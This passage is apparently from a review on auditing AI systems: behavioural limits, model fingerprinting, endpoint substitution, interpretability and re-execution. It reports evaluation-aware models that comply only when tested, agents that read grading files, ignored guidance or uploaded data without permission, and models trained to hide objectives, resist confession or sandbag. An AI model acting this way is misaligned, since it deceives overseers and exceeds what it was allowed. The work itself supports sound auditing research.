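where P_A and P_B are the proportions in the ordinary records of patients who received A and B. In the example, the left side is 40% and the right side is 20% + 60%, so the observer can't rule out A. With the treatments swapped, the comparison is 20% against 100%, so the observer can't rule out B either. The theorem has a slightly longer formula for systems that also see information about the patient before choosing.

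If the condition holds, no world model that fits the records would lead the system to choose A. If it fails for every alternative to A, there are always two models that fit the records equally well, and A is worth choosing under one but not the other.

The bounds can still be useful. Suppose that 90% of patients already had healthy blood pressure. Suppose also that 80% of those who received B both had healthy blood pressure and recovered, compared with only 30% of those who received A. B would then cure at least 80% of patients who took the drug, and A at most 40%, so the system would certainly recommend B. Predictions are safest when the new circumstances were already common in the old records. Even in the original example, the records narrow the possible advantage of B over A from a range of −100 to +100 percentage points to a range of −40 to +80.

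These results rest on strong assumptions. The system must behave as if it had a world model and always chose the option with the best expected result. The model must be right about the effects of every choice in the original circumstances, a condition that Bellot and colleagues call *grounding*. The observer must know the exact probabilities of all relevant events for both treatments, including how well each treatment worked, which is far more than a list of recommendations. A real system might break the first two assumptions by making mistakes, and could then make a choice that the theorem rules out. An observer with less information could rule out fewer choices.

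### Systems that respond to signs of a test

A system may behave differently when it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls a system *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on some signal correlated with being tested, such as the wording of a question or the layout of a task. A signal counts as correlated if it has any positive *mutual information* with the test, which means that knowing one changes the probability of the other. The term doesn't imply consciousness or an intention to deceive, so a system that has merely learned habits that work on test questions also qualifies.

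Suppose one van is programmed to keep to the speed limit when it detects an inspector's tracking device and to speed otherwise, while another van always keeps to the limit. While the device is attached, the two vans produce the same record, however long the inspector watches. This is a harder problem than finding a keypad's hidden code, which a patient tester will eventually enter. More trips with the device attached won't expose the speeding van, because the device is what triggers it to keep to the limit.

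Santos-Grueiro generalises this argument. An *alignment hypothesis* specifies how a system would act in every possible situation. A test verifies a hypothesis only if no other hypothesis would give the same probabilities for everything the tester could observe. The theorem is that when systems may be evaluation-aware, passing a finite test can't identify a single hypothesis, only a set of hypotheses that look the same during the test, which may include both vans.

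The theorem assumes that the tester sees only behaviour during the test, and that some possible systems can recognise a signal that they are being tested and act on it. It therefore doesn't show that any particular system does this. To demonstrate that it can happen, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary training methods to make a small language model comply when a prompt clearly signalled a test and act differently in other contexts.

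Evaluation awareness in this weak sense is not enough to pass every test. If a system sometimes mistakes a test for ordinary use and misbehaves, enough independent tests will probably catch it. To look exactly like a compliant system, it must misbehave only in response to signals that never occur in a test. A tester can make this harder by copying ordinary use more closely, and an inspector could hide the tracking device. Santos-Grueiro also stresses that tests remain useful for finding failures. A failure shows that the system can misbehave, even though a pass is evidence only about the kind of situation tested.

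### Watching steps as well as results

Many false matches happen because the observer records too little. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluations of AI agents should examine how an agent reaches a result. They compare two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by looking for shared values and the other by making threats. An observer could tell them apart from a transcript but not from the discount alone.

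The paper also describes earlier cases from robotics. In one, a controller that could only switch motors fully on or fully off scored as well as conventional controllers in simulation, although such abrupt movements could damage a real machine. The difference would be immediately obvious from a record of its actions. In another, simple oscillators that used no sensor readings were competitive with learned walking programs. When the sensors were noisy, the learned programs got much worse while the oscillators kept walking. Researchers had to disturb the system to find this difference, as Cherep and colleagues recommend.

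An agent's own log can leave out much of what the agent does. If the agent runs a script that reads a user's private keys and uploads them, the log may show one command and nothing about the keys. The system in *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) therefore records agents from outside. It runs an agent in an isolated environment and records the requests that the agent and every program it starts make to the operating system, along with their network traffic. It then summarises each run as a list of the commands, files and hosts the agent used, with a count for each.

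Bühler and colleagues ran agents built on three language models on 77 tasks, three times per task. In 92.2% of comparisons, repeated runs of one task were more similar to each other than sets of runs that included a different task. The summaries are therefore good for telling which task an agent was doing, but this figure doesn't measure how good they would be for telling which model or program was doing it.

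The records also showed differences that did not appear in the results. Among the tasks where all three runs passed every test, the agent did things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases, read the files used for grading in 7%, and ignored the developers' guidance in 17%. In one task, an agent had to find fake references in a bibliography and was told to look each one up in scholarly databases. Its searches failed or gave unclear results, so it relied partly on the odd-looking identification numbers of three entries. It named the right three and passed all nine tests. An agent that had confirmed each reference properly would have given the same answer, but might do much better on a bibliography where the fake references had ordinary-looking numbers.

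Such records can matter even when the answer is right. Bühler and colleagues cite a case OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent already had the correct data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public website without permission, just to get a web address it could cite.

Recording a system's steps doesn't remove the limits described above. Santos-Grueiro's definition of a test lets the tester see a full record of the interaction, so the theorem still applies to a system that takes different steps when nobody is testing it. Recording ordinary use avoids that problem, but only for the situations that have come up so far. A complete list of the medical system's recommendations, tests and calculations of past recovery rates also wouldn't show what it would do for patients on the new drug, unless its steps included the relevant part of its world model.

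What counts as a step also depends on the level at which someone observes the system. A record of commands may not show what a script does after a command starts it, and a record of requests to the operating system may not show the multiplications a language model performed to produce them. If two agents were identical except that one used the Clock algorithm and the other used the Pizza algorithm, the record would show the same commands, files and hosts for both.

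Records of a program's processes and connections may not even show whether it uses a language model. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tried to find AI agents that employees had installed without permission. A typical agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands, but so do many ordinary tools, such as an administrator's maintenance script. They argue that every agent has a *behavioural twin*, the same program connected to a service that isn't AI. In their tests, two detection rules that used only this data raised a false alarm for every twin.

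Canale and Soulis then built a detector that also checks the remote service against a list of known AI providers. It raised no false alarms for the twins and found every one of 12 artificial agents in most of its runs, although it detected an intermittently active agent in about one scan in three. The trial used a single computer and was too small to rank detectors reliably. But the improvement came from knowing which service was at the other end of the connection, information that the behavioural rules didn't have.

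## Identifying a system from a list of known candidates

A list of known candidates, like the list of AI providers that Canale and Soulis gave their detector, can also help an observer who sees only behaviour. The observer collects samples from each candidate beforehand, then finds which candidate's samples the unknown system's outputs most resemble. Researchers have used this method to identify individual Go programs, language models and web-browsing agents, often with very few errors.

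### Telling Go players apart

Coquidé, Georgeot and Giraud (2017), in *Distinguishing humans from computers in the game of go*, compared 8,000 games by human amateurs with 8,000 games by each of two programs, GNU Go and Fuego. GNU Go is deterministic, so they gave it a different seed for each game. Fuego uses Monte Carlo search. The researchers also had 50 games by AlphaGo, which beat world champions in 2016 and 2017.

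They described each move by the eight points around it. Each point can be empty, black or white, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. After allowing for the edges of the board and treating rotations, reflections and colour swaps as the same, they had 1,107 patterns. For each move, they found the next move played less than four points away and drew an arrow from the first move's pattern to the second's. Thousands of games produced a network of patterns, with a count on each arrow of how often one pattern followed the other.

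The number of arrows at each pattern was too similar across the networks to tell the players apart. *PageRank*, a method of ranking web pages, worked better. A pattern's PageRank is the share of time a walker would spend there if they usually followed arrows in proportion to their counts and occasionally jumped to a random pattern. Of the 20 highest-ranked patterns in the human games, 18 were also in Fuego's top 20, but only 12 were in GNU Go's.

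To find out how much of this was luck, the researchers split the games into groups and measured how far the rankings disagreed. Two random rankings would have a disagreement score of about 450.

| Games per group | Human and human | GNU Go and GNU Go | Human and GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 44 | 24 | 193 |
| 1,000 | 67 | 44 | 199 |

The difference between humans and GNU Go was therefore several times larger than the variation within either. GNU Go and Fuego also differed from each other by more than chance would explain, and even AlphaGo's 50 games seemed distinct from the human ones.

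Coquidé and colleagues compared collections of games and never tried to classify a single game. Zyga (2017) therefore overstates the result in *Distinguishing between humans and computers in the game of go* by reporting that it is surprisingly easy to tell whether a human or a computer is playing a game. Coquidé and colleagues also go too far when they claim to distinguish deterministic from random algorithms. Their only deterministic program was a relatively weak player, which may be why its games differed from Fuego's. To show that the type of algorithm made the difference, they would have needed several programs of each type.

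### Comparing a service with the genuine model

Customers usually reach a commercial language model through an *endpoint*, an address that accepts text and returns text. A seller could save money by running a cheaper model there under the advertised name. An auditor can test for this in four steps:

1. Send questions to a trusted copy of the model, usually the developer's own service, and record the answers.
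2. Send the same questions to the endpoint under test.
3. Calculate how much the two sets of answers differ.
4. Report a mismatch only if that difference is larger than 95% of the differences that arise between two samples from the genuine model. The genuine model will then fail about one test in twenty.

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin turned this kind of identification into a formal statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*, which most later work builds on. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that Gao and her colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with Meta's own weights.

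Their test compares answers in pairs and calculates

difference = S(genuine, genuine) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(genuine, service)

where S is the average similarity between two answers from the sources in brackets. Suppose the auditor asks for a colour and counts two answers as having similarity 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The genuine model answers "blue" 80% of the time and "red" 20%, while the service gives each half the time. Two genuine answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two answers from the service match with probability 0.5, and one of each also match with probability 0.5. The difference is 0.68 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.18. If both sources had the same distribution, it would be zero.

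Even two samples from the same system differ a little by chance. To allow for this, the auditor can mix all the answers, split them into two groups at random and recalculate the difference, perhaps a thousand times. If hardly any of the random splits produce a difference as large as the original, chance is a poor explanation for it.

### Identifying a model from one-word answers

Bruckner found that very short answers are enough to tell models apart. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly gave 47, Llama 3.3 mostly gave 53, and Qwen3-Max gave 42 every time. Bruckner put ten requests of this kind to 165 models in four languages, for a total of $34.44. The distance between two models was measured on a scale from 0, if both gave each answer with the same frequency, to 1, if they had no answers in common. The distance was typically 0.14 between two halves of one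 model's answers and 0.46 between the answers of different models.

An auditor who uses this distance has to choose a cut-off. If they choose it so that false alarms and missed substitutions are equally common, each error rate is 7.3%, or 10.6% with only about 120 queries. The miss rate is an average over all pairs of models, and in many pairs the two models are very different. A dishonest seller might well substitute a cheaper relative of the advertised model, which would be harder to catch.

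Parikh's method picks the most likely model from a list of 94. Each answer gives each model a score of

(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)

where N is the number of recorded answers that the model has given to the question, n is how many of them were this answer, and V is the number of different answers that all the models have given, plus one. Suppose the question is "Name a smell", N is 8 and V is 20. A model that has said "petrichor" six times scores 6.1/10, or 0.61, when the unknown system says "petrichor". A model that has never said it scores 0.01. That one answer multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by 61. Multiplying the scores for all the answers amounts to using Bayes' rule with equal starting probabilities.

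The method identified the exact model 28.1% of the time from five answers, 92.5% from 40 and 98.4% from 96, compared with 1.1% for guessing. In a blind test on a second hosting service, it identified all ten models, although with so few models the true success rate could be as low as 69%. Adding a short instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant" before the question reduced accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

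Parikh then tested 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, and 92 matched the model they claimed to serve. The clearest exception was an endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Its answers were closest to those of Google's Gemma 4, while Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates by similarity. When asked what it was, it usually said Gemma 4. The bills also pointed to Gemma 4, because providers charge by the token and models divide text into tokens differently. Three test messages were billed as 20, 43 and 24 tokens, the same as for Gemma 4 elsewhere, whereas the counts for Maverick are 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release, but did not explain the token counts.

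An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 looked like the older Kimi K2. Parikh found that other providers' K2.5 endpoints also looked like K2 when their step-by-step reasoning was turned off, so this endpoint may have served the right model with reasoning off. The fingerprint can't distinguish this from a substitution, because the answers are the same in both cases. The other two exceptions remain unexplained.

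### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies models by their answers to factual questions instead of their arbitrary choices. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, and a model's answers about very obscure facts change from one attempt to the next. The method therefore uses questions between these extremes, which a model answers consistently, though sometimes wrongly, and which other models often answer differently. Consistent mistakes are as useful as correct answers because the test measures agreement with the genuine model. In tests of four models, each repeated its own earlier answers 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models gave those same answers 44% to 79% of the time.

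To find such questions, the auditor asks the genuine model to suggest items with numerical values, asks about each item several times under different settings, and keeps the questions with stable answers. The auditor then asks those questions once more to measure how often the model's answers change.

Fang and colleagues kept 224 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave inconsistent answers to three of them (1.3%). Its true rate of disagreement might be higher, so they use the top of a 99% confidence range, about 4.4%. A system with that rate would produce 16 or more mismatches only about 4% of the time, so an auditor with a 5% limit on false alarms reports a mismatch at 16 or more. A different model that disagreed on even 21% of the questions would produce about 47 mismatches and almost certainly fail.

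Fang and colleagues tried this on 16 endpoints from eight model families. They excluded cases in which the seller substituted a model from a more expensive class, since no seller would gain from that. The test detected all 155 remaining substitutions. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials with genuine models, or in 28 later trials with a larger set of models. These 44 trials are still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

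A seller could also use the cheap model for only some requests. In simulations with eight pairs of models, a version of the test that sends every question twice caught 95% of such sellers only when the cheap model answered at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the pair.

### Honest differences that look like substitution

Two honest providers can serve the same model and get different outputs, because one may add hidden instructions before each message, discourage repetition, or store the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Hidden text seems to be common. Parikh found that OpenRouter billed 1,247 tokens for a one-line question to Grok 4.7, compared with 12 for the same question to GPT-4o.

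Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. The typical distance within a pair was 0.23, higher than the 0.14 between two halves of a single model's answers. Ten pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Some of these providers may have been dishonest, but distance alone isn't enough to identify them.

A second test in Parikh's audit compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model. Significant differences appeared at 22 of the 96 endpoints, but 18 of those still matched the claimed model better than any other model on the list. Testing whether two endpoints have the same distribution of answers is therefore much stricter than testing which candidate an endpoint most resembles.

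Asking the strict question can lead to many false accusations. Fang and colleagues ran 30 trials with genuine models while varying the hidden instructions, the temperature and the use of retrieved documents. Model Equality Testing wrongly reported a mismatch in 29 of them. LLMmap, which identifies models from their answers to a fixed set of questions, was wrong in 19, and KBF was never wrong. Fang and colleagues designed KBF and chose the settings, so an independent comparison might be less favourable to it.

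A more lenient cut-off can instead miss real substitutions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adjusted Model Equality Testing to accept a wide range of settings that an honest seller might use. In tests with 200 requests, the adjusted method never detected a seller who used a cheaper model for 10% of them.

Mei and colleagues, who published their work under the name of a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, propose a test that needs the claimed model's weights. The auditor runs a copy of the model and calculates how surprising it would find each token of a reply. A token's *surprisal*, s, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The score for a whole reply is

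z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

where H is the average surprisal that the model's own choices would have at that point, σ² is the variance, and both sums run over all the tokens. Replies that the model could easily have written score near zero.

If an honest provider uses an unusual temperature or adds hidden instructions, all the replies tend to become more or less surprising together. The auditor therefore looks for the temperature at which the sum of the scores is closest to zero, which removes much of this shared shift. A substitute that answers only a few requests still leaves a few very surprising replies. The auditor counts the replies that score above 3 and reports a mismatch if the count exceeds what honest settings normally produce. In one set of tests, the limit was 7 replies out of 200.

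The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 endpoints that the researchers had classified as honest. They also built mixtures in which a cheaper model wrote 10% of 200 replies. In 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings, the test detected the substitute at least 69% of the time. But it almost always missed one substitute, a deployment of an earlier release of the same model. With long replies, it detected this one at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the replies replaced.

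The auditor needs a list of honest settings as well as a reference model, because omitting a setting can lead to a false accusation. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of their calibration, the false-alarm rate at one model developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%. Even a complete list might not be enough for a long conversation, where earlier text can alter the fingerprint.

### Services that resell access

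Some companies resell access to leading models without disclosing where they get it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They used LLMmap to test eight models at each of three services. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. Three more matched the advertised model, but at an unusually large distance.

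Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three honest and three dishonest. It wrongly flagged the honest ones as dishonest in 3% of trials and missed the dishonest ones in 5%. At that false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one mismatch, so chance alone can't explain 11. Differences in how the services set up their models might explain some of the 11, since LLMmap produced many more false alarms in Fang and colleagues' trials with varied settings.

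A mismatch is also stronger evidence against the advertised model than for the closest match. At two services, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but at distances of 20.9 and 23.5, compared with 13.1 between the official GPT-5 endpoint and its own reference. LLMmap always reports the nearest model on its list, so the real one may have been missing from that list. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports an identification but does not prove it.

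A correct match doesn't guarantee normal behaviour. All three services' endpoints for Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that model, but they answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own endpoint. The researchers could not establish why.

Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints on six similar platforms and found 7 that were inconsistent with the genuine model, two of them close to the cut-off. Six of the seven were advertised as Claude models. On one platform, answers from the endpoint for Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the genuine model's on 48% of the questions, while repeated answers from the genuine model differed on only 4.3%. Seven platforms sold this model at two prices. The cheaper version failed the test on five of them and the more expensive version on one. This makes cost-cutting a plausible explanation, but the test can't show which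 model was running or whether the sellers had only changed the genuine model's settings.

### Missing candidates and imitation

Parikh's method works from a closed list, so it always returns one of its 94 models. If the system is running a model that isn't on the list, the method returns the most closely related model that is. With an open list, the answer can also be "none of these", which requires a rule for when the best match is too poor to accept. Identification tends to be harder with an open list. Parikh cites an earlier method, FLIPS, that identified 96% of 237 model configurations with a closed list but 90% with an open one.

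Bruckner and Fang et al. avoid part of this problem by testing one claim at a time. An auditor can test whether an endpoint behaves like GPT-5 without having samples from every possible substitute. But the detection rates they report apply only to the substitutes they tried, and a new model might resemble the advertised one more closely.

Similar fingerprints can also suggest that one model was built from another. Parikh found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, was as close to one of Alibaba's open Qwen models as two halves of a single model's answers typically are to each other. Parikh also found that each model was the other's nearest neighbour. This is good evidence that the two answer alike, but it doesn't prove that Writer built Palmyra X5 from the Qwen model. Further training can hide such a relationship. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama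 3.3, yet its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model.

All these tests require trusted samples of the genuine model, and the auditor has to collect new ones when the developer updates it. The auditor must also be able to repeat questions, or at least ask many of them, and the seller must not be able to fake the results.

Bruckner describes three kinds of dishonest seller. Some take no precautions against an audit. Others recognise the auditor's questions and forward them to the genuine model. Auditors can make this harder by rewording their questions. Fang and colleagues still caught every substitution they tested after another model had rewritten their questions. The most determined sellers imitate the genuine model's answers, but Bruckner argues that doing so for every ordinary question would amount to running the model itself.

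That argument holds only if the seller can't predict the questions. If an auditor always used Parikh's 96 published questions, the seller could pass with a table of how often the genuine model gives each answer. Such a table would be a tiny version of Block's conversation machine and would take very little computation to run. Parikh suggests keeping some questions secret, but has not tested whether this works.

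### What a fingerprint identifies

Fingerprints can also come from the software around a language model. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) studied seven AI agents that operate a web browser. Each agent carried out 1,000 trials on a website built for the study, booking flights, shopping or posting in a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks. The researchers then trained a classifier on four-fifths of the records and tested it on the rest.

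The classifier scored 0.82 (1 means no mistakes) when it used only browser properties, such as screen size and fonts, and 0.999 when it used typing, scrolling and mouse movements instead. It detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial system detected only one. The comparison favours the classifier because it had learned from the same agents doing the same tasks.

Some differences were easy to see. ChatGPT Agent pasted text with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Another agent, Skyvern, inserted all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once and typed the rest with about 10 milliseconds between keys. Wang and colleagues found this rule in Skyvern's public code.

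The typing pattern therefore identifies Skyvern's automation code. It would probably stay the same if the developers replaced only the language model, but would change if they rewrote the typing routine.

One-word answers and remembered facts depend mostly on a model's weights, not on the code that runs them. An auditor who matches a fingerprint can therefore tell which known model is probably answering, but not what program runs it or what method its weights have learned for a task such as addition.

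An observer who identifies a program can sometimes look up its method. Coquidé and colleagues knew that Fuego uses Monte Carlo search before they analysed any of its games. Someone who matched an unknown player's games to Fuego's could then find out how Fuego works from its documentation and code, rather than from the games. If the player were a program that wasn't on the list, its nearest match could use a completely different method.

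## What internal records, source code and re-running add

A fingerprint can suggest which known model is answering, but the company that runs a system has much better evidence. An auditor given access by contract or by law may be able to time the system's steps, see the probability of each token, record the network's internal activity, read the source code or run the system again. These kinds of access remove different uncertainties, and even someone who has all of a network's weights may be unable to tell which algorithm it runs.

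### Timing and token probabilities

Timing can show where a system keeps its data, as well as hinting at its method. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a way to check an AI treaty between rival states. It includes a *memory challenge*, in which an inspector asks a machine for randomly chosen pieces of the data its owner claims it holds, and times the replies. The machine can read its own memory in about 0.1 microseconds but needs 1 to 2 to fetch data from a neighbouring machine, so a slow reply suggests the data is elsewhere. Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this between neighbouring servers.

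If a service reports the probabilities from which it drew each token, an observer doesn't have to estimate them by repeating the question. It took about 265 runs to distinguish a program that picks option A 50% of the time from one that picks it 60% of the time. With reported probabilities, one run would show the 50% or the 60%, apart from small rounding differences.

The observer then has to trust the provider's report. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run the genuine model over it and send the resulting figures. The figures would be correct for the text even though the model hadn't written it. But this wouldn't help a provider save money by substituting a cheaper model, because it would have to run the genuine model too.

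Averages are easier to fake. Suppose a seller serves a compressed copy of a model, with each weight stored in 4 bits. The seller can adjust the copy's temperature until the genuine model gives the copy's tokens the same average probability as its own tokens. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, a detector based on average probability did little better than guessing.

### Recordings from inside a network

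A network's *activations*, the values its units take as it runs, can reveal a difference between two models even when both choose the same token. Karvonen and colleagues had the provider reduce the activations for each token to a few numbers. The verifier ran the declared model over the same text, reduced its activations in the same way and measured the distance between the two sets. This detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly from two tokens, whereas a test that compared only the tokens needed about 300.

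Such a recording can confirm which weights a provider used, but finding the algorithm those weights carry out is harder. Recordings could distinguish the parity network from the chain because the experimenter had two exact wiring diagrams to choose between. Someone studying an ordinary trained network has to propose candidate algorithms and then look for signs of them.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this search leads to a single answer. They trained a tiny network, with two layers of three units between its inputs and its output, to compute XOR, which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. They counted 56 formulas of limited depth that compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Another checks separately whether only the first input is on and whether only the second is on, and its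 output is on if either is true.

To test the first algorithm, a researcher picks a group of units that might hold the intermediate result "at least one input is on". The researcher runs the network with only the first input on, which turns the output on, and then replaces those units' values with the values they had when both inputs were off. If the units hold that intermediate result, the output should go off. A mapping between an algorithm and a network is perfect if every such replacement has the effect the algorithm predicts.

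Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms on one network and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm. They also worked in the opposite direction, first finding 85 parts of the network that could each compute XOR on their own, then working out which logical steps the units in each part might represent. The parts had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

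These totals overstate the uncertainty about the algorithm, because many of the mappings place the same algorithm in different units. The more important result is that both candidates passed. The researchers knew every weight and could calculate the network's output for any input, but they had no agreed way to choose between two descriptions of how it produced that output.

The problem was worse in larger networks. When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that could do those layers' work. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might be different, but think anyone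 who claims this needs to show why.

One could reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. If two explanations both predict what a network does and show how to change it, an engineer can use either. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention that researchers defended an interpretability method this way after critics argued that it might activate normally dormant pathways. The reply is less helpful to an auditor who wants to predict unfamiliar cases, where two explanations that have agreed so far might differ.

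Another reply is to make the tests stricter. Choosing the simplest explanation did not identify a single one in these experiments, and it seems odd to reject an entirely different algorithm because it needs one more unit. Méloux and colleagues would rather require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving any part out. They don't show that only one explanation would meet this requirement, and they think it possible that no realistic standard would narrow the explanations to one.

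### Comparing the internals of two models

An auditor who only wants to know how a new model differs from an old one may not need to identify either model's algorithm. Programmers review an update with a "diff" tool, which shows the lines that have changed. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) applies this idea to language models, including models with different designs.

The method breaks each model's activations into *features*, patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept or behaviour. It sorts them into one section for features that both models share and a separate section for each model's own features. Earlier tools had no separate sections, so they tended to match features across the models even when there was no real equivalent. To check what a feature does, researchers suppress or amplify it while the model runs and see how the output changes.

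When the researchers compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, they found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do, and amplifying it produced strongly pro-government statements. In Llama, they found a feature for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it made the answers more nationalistic, but suppressing it had no noticeable effect. The Llama feature can therefore produce nationalistic answers, but there is little evidence that it shapes the model's ordinary ones.

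The method found the first feature in all five repetitions and the second in four. It is useful for deciding where to look, but one comparison can produce thousands of features, and only a few of them may matter. It also does not show whether a developer intended a difference or the training data produced it by accident. The researchers tested it only on fairly small open models.

### Searching for a hidden objective

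Researchers have also tested auditing by training a secret into a model and asking other people to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were rewarded, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it. In a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

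Four teams are too few to show whether a result is due to the kind of access a team had or to its skill, and no team can repeat the search once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, four for each of 14 secret behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The four versions combine two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess to it. All 56 can run on the same code, so the secret behaviours are stored in the weights.

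The auditor questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of audits succeeded. The best extra tool, which needed no access to internals, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another model wrote many varied openings, the model under test continued them as plain text, and the auditor read the results.

Tools that read or changed activations were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly reduced it on models with the more effective training against confession. One model had a secret bias against AI regulation. The auditor found this bias in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone and in 8 of 16 when it could also see the model's features, but in 15 of 16 with one of the tools that used only outputs.

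Internals may still contain at least as much information as outputs, because the auditor often misread or ignored what the tools showed. When researchers altered activations to make a model more honest, it often made false confessions of faults, and the auditor wasted time investigating them. A more capable auditor might get more from the same tools. The secrets were also artificial, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours which emerge more gradually in training may be harder to find.

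An audit can also fail because there is little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compares 13 AuditBench models with ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only 7 showed their supposed secret on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it and also showed it much more often than ordinary Qwen did.

### Source code and Rice's theorem

A fleet manager who read the source code of the route planner in the red and blue vans would learn how each van chooses a road, but couldn't predict which road it will take tomorrow without also knowing its two stored estimates. The code for a language model is even less informative, because most of what determines the model's answers is in the weights.

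But code does let us prove things that hold whatever a system has learned. Suppose every trip takes between 15 and 60 minutes. Both estimates start at 25, and the planner changes an estimate only by averaging it with a trip time. No estimate can therefore fall below 15 or rise above 60. Nobody could establish this for every possible history by watching the vans.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no automatic procedure can always tell from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. For example, if a checker could always tell whether a program will ever display an E, as the faulty keypad did, we could use it to tell whether any given program finishes. We would switch off the program's display and add a final instruction to display an E, so the new program would display an E only if the original one finishes. But Alan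 Turing had already proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell whether every program finishes.

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) applies Rice's theorem to AI agents. In Jilk's model, an agent and its environment take turns, and the agent's next action can depend on everything that has happened so far. A set of rules divides all possible histories into good and bad. The rules must forbid something but always leave the agent at least one permitted action. An agent passes if, after any good history, its next action keeps the history good. Because some agents pass and others fail, Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide which ones pass.

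It can still be possible to prove that a particular program obeys a rule. An agent that never does anything obviously obeys a rule against harmful actions, and Jilk accepts that developers might prove much more about a real agent. However, they would have to redo the proof whenever they changed the code. If the agent learned, the proof would also have to cover every history it could learn from. Covering every history was easy for the planner because averaging is so simple. A checker can also avoid the limit by sometimes answering "don't know".

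Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. In principle, someone could check a language model with fixed weights by trying every conversation up to its maximum length, but there are far too many.

Jilk also considers putting a filter between an agent and the world. The filter checks each proposed action and replaces any that breaks the rules. Developers would have to verify only the filter, which would keep working if the agent's code or knowledge changed, so nobody would need to identify the agent's program. But a computer must be able to apply the rules, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the filter. The filter also checks actions, while people usually care about their consequences.

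A proof is only as reliable as whatever checked it. Yampolskiy (2016) notes in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* that checking the checker requires another checker, and so on without end. More checks can therefore increase confidence in a proof but never make it complete.

### Running the system again

*Re-execution* means running the declared program again on the recorded inputs, knowledge and seed, and checking that the same output results. It works like this:

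1. **Commit.** For each step, the operator records the program, the knowledge, the input, the seed and the output, and gives the auditor a *hash* of the record. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash, so the operator can't change the record later, although the auditor can't read it yet.
2. **Sample.** The auditor later picks some of the records at random.
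3. **Run again.** The operator supplies those records. The auditor checks them against the hashes and runs the program.
4. **Compare.** The new output should be the same as the recorded one.

Suppose the auditor re-runs the planner on Tuesday's records for the two vans. The red van's estimates were 30 minutes for the north road and 25 for the south, so the planner sends it south again. The blue van's were 20 and 25, so the planner sends it north again. The same program reproduces both choices, which differ because the vans' stored estimates differ.

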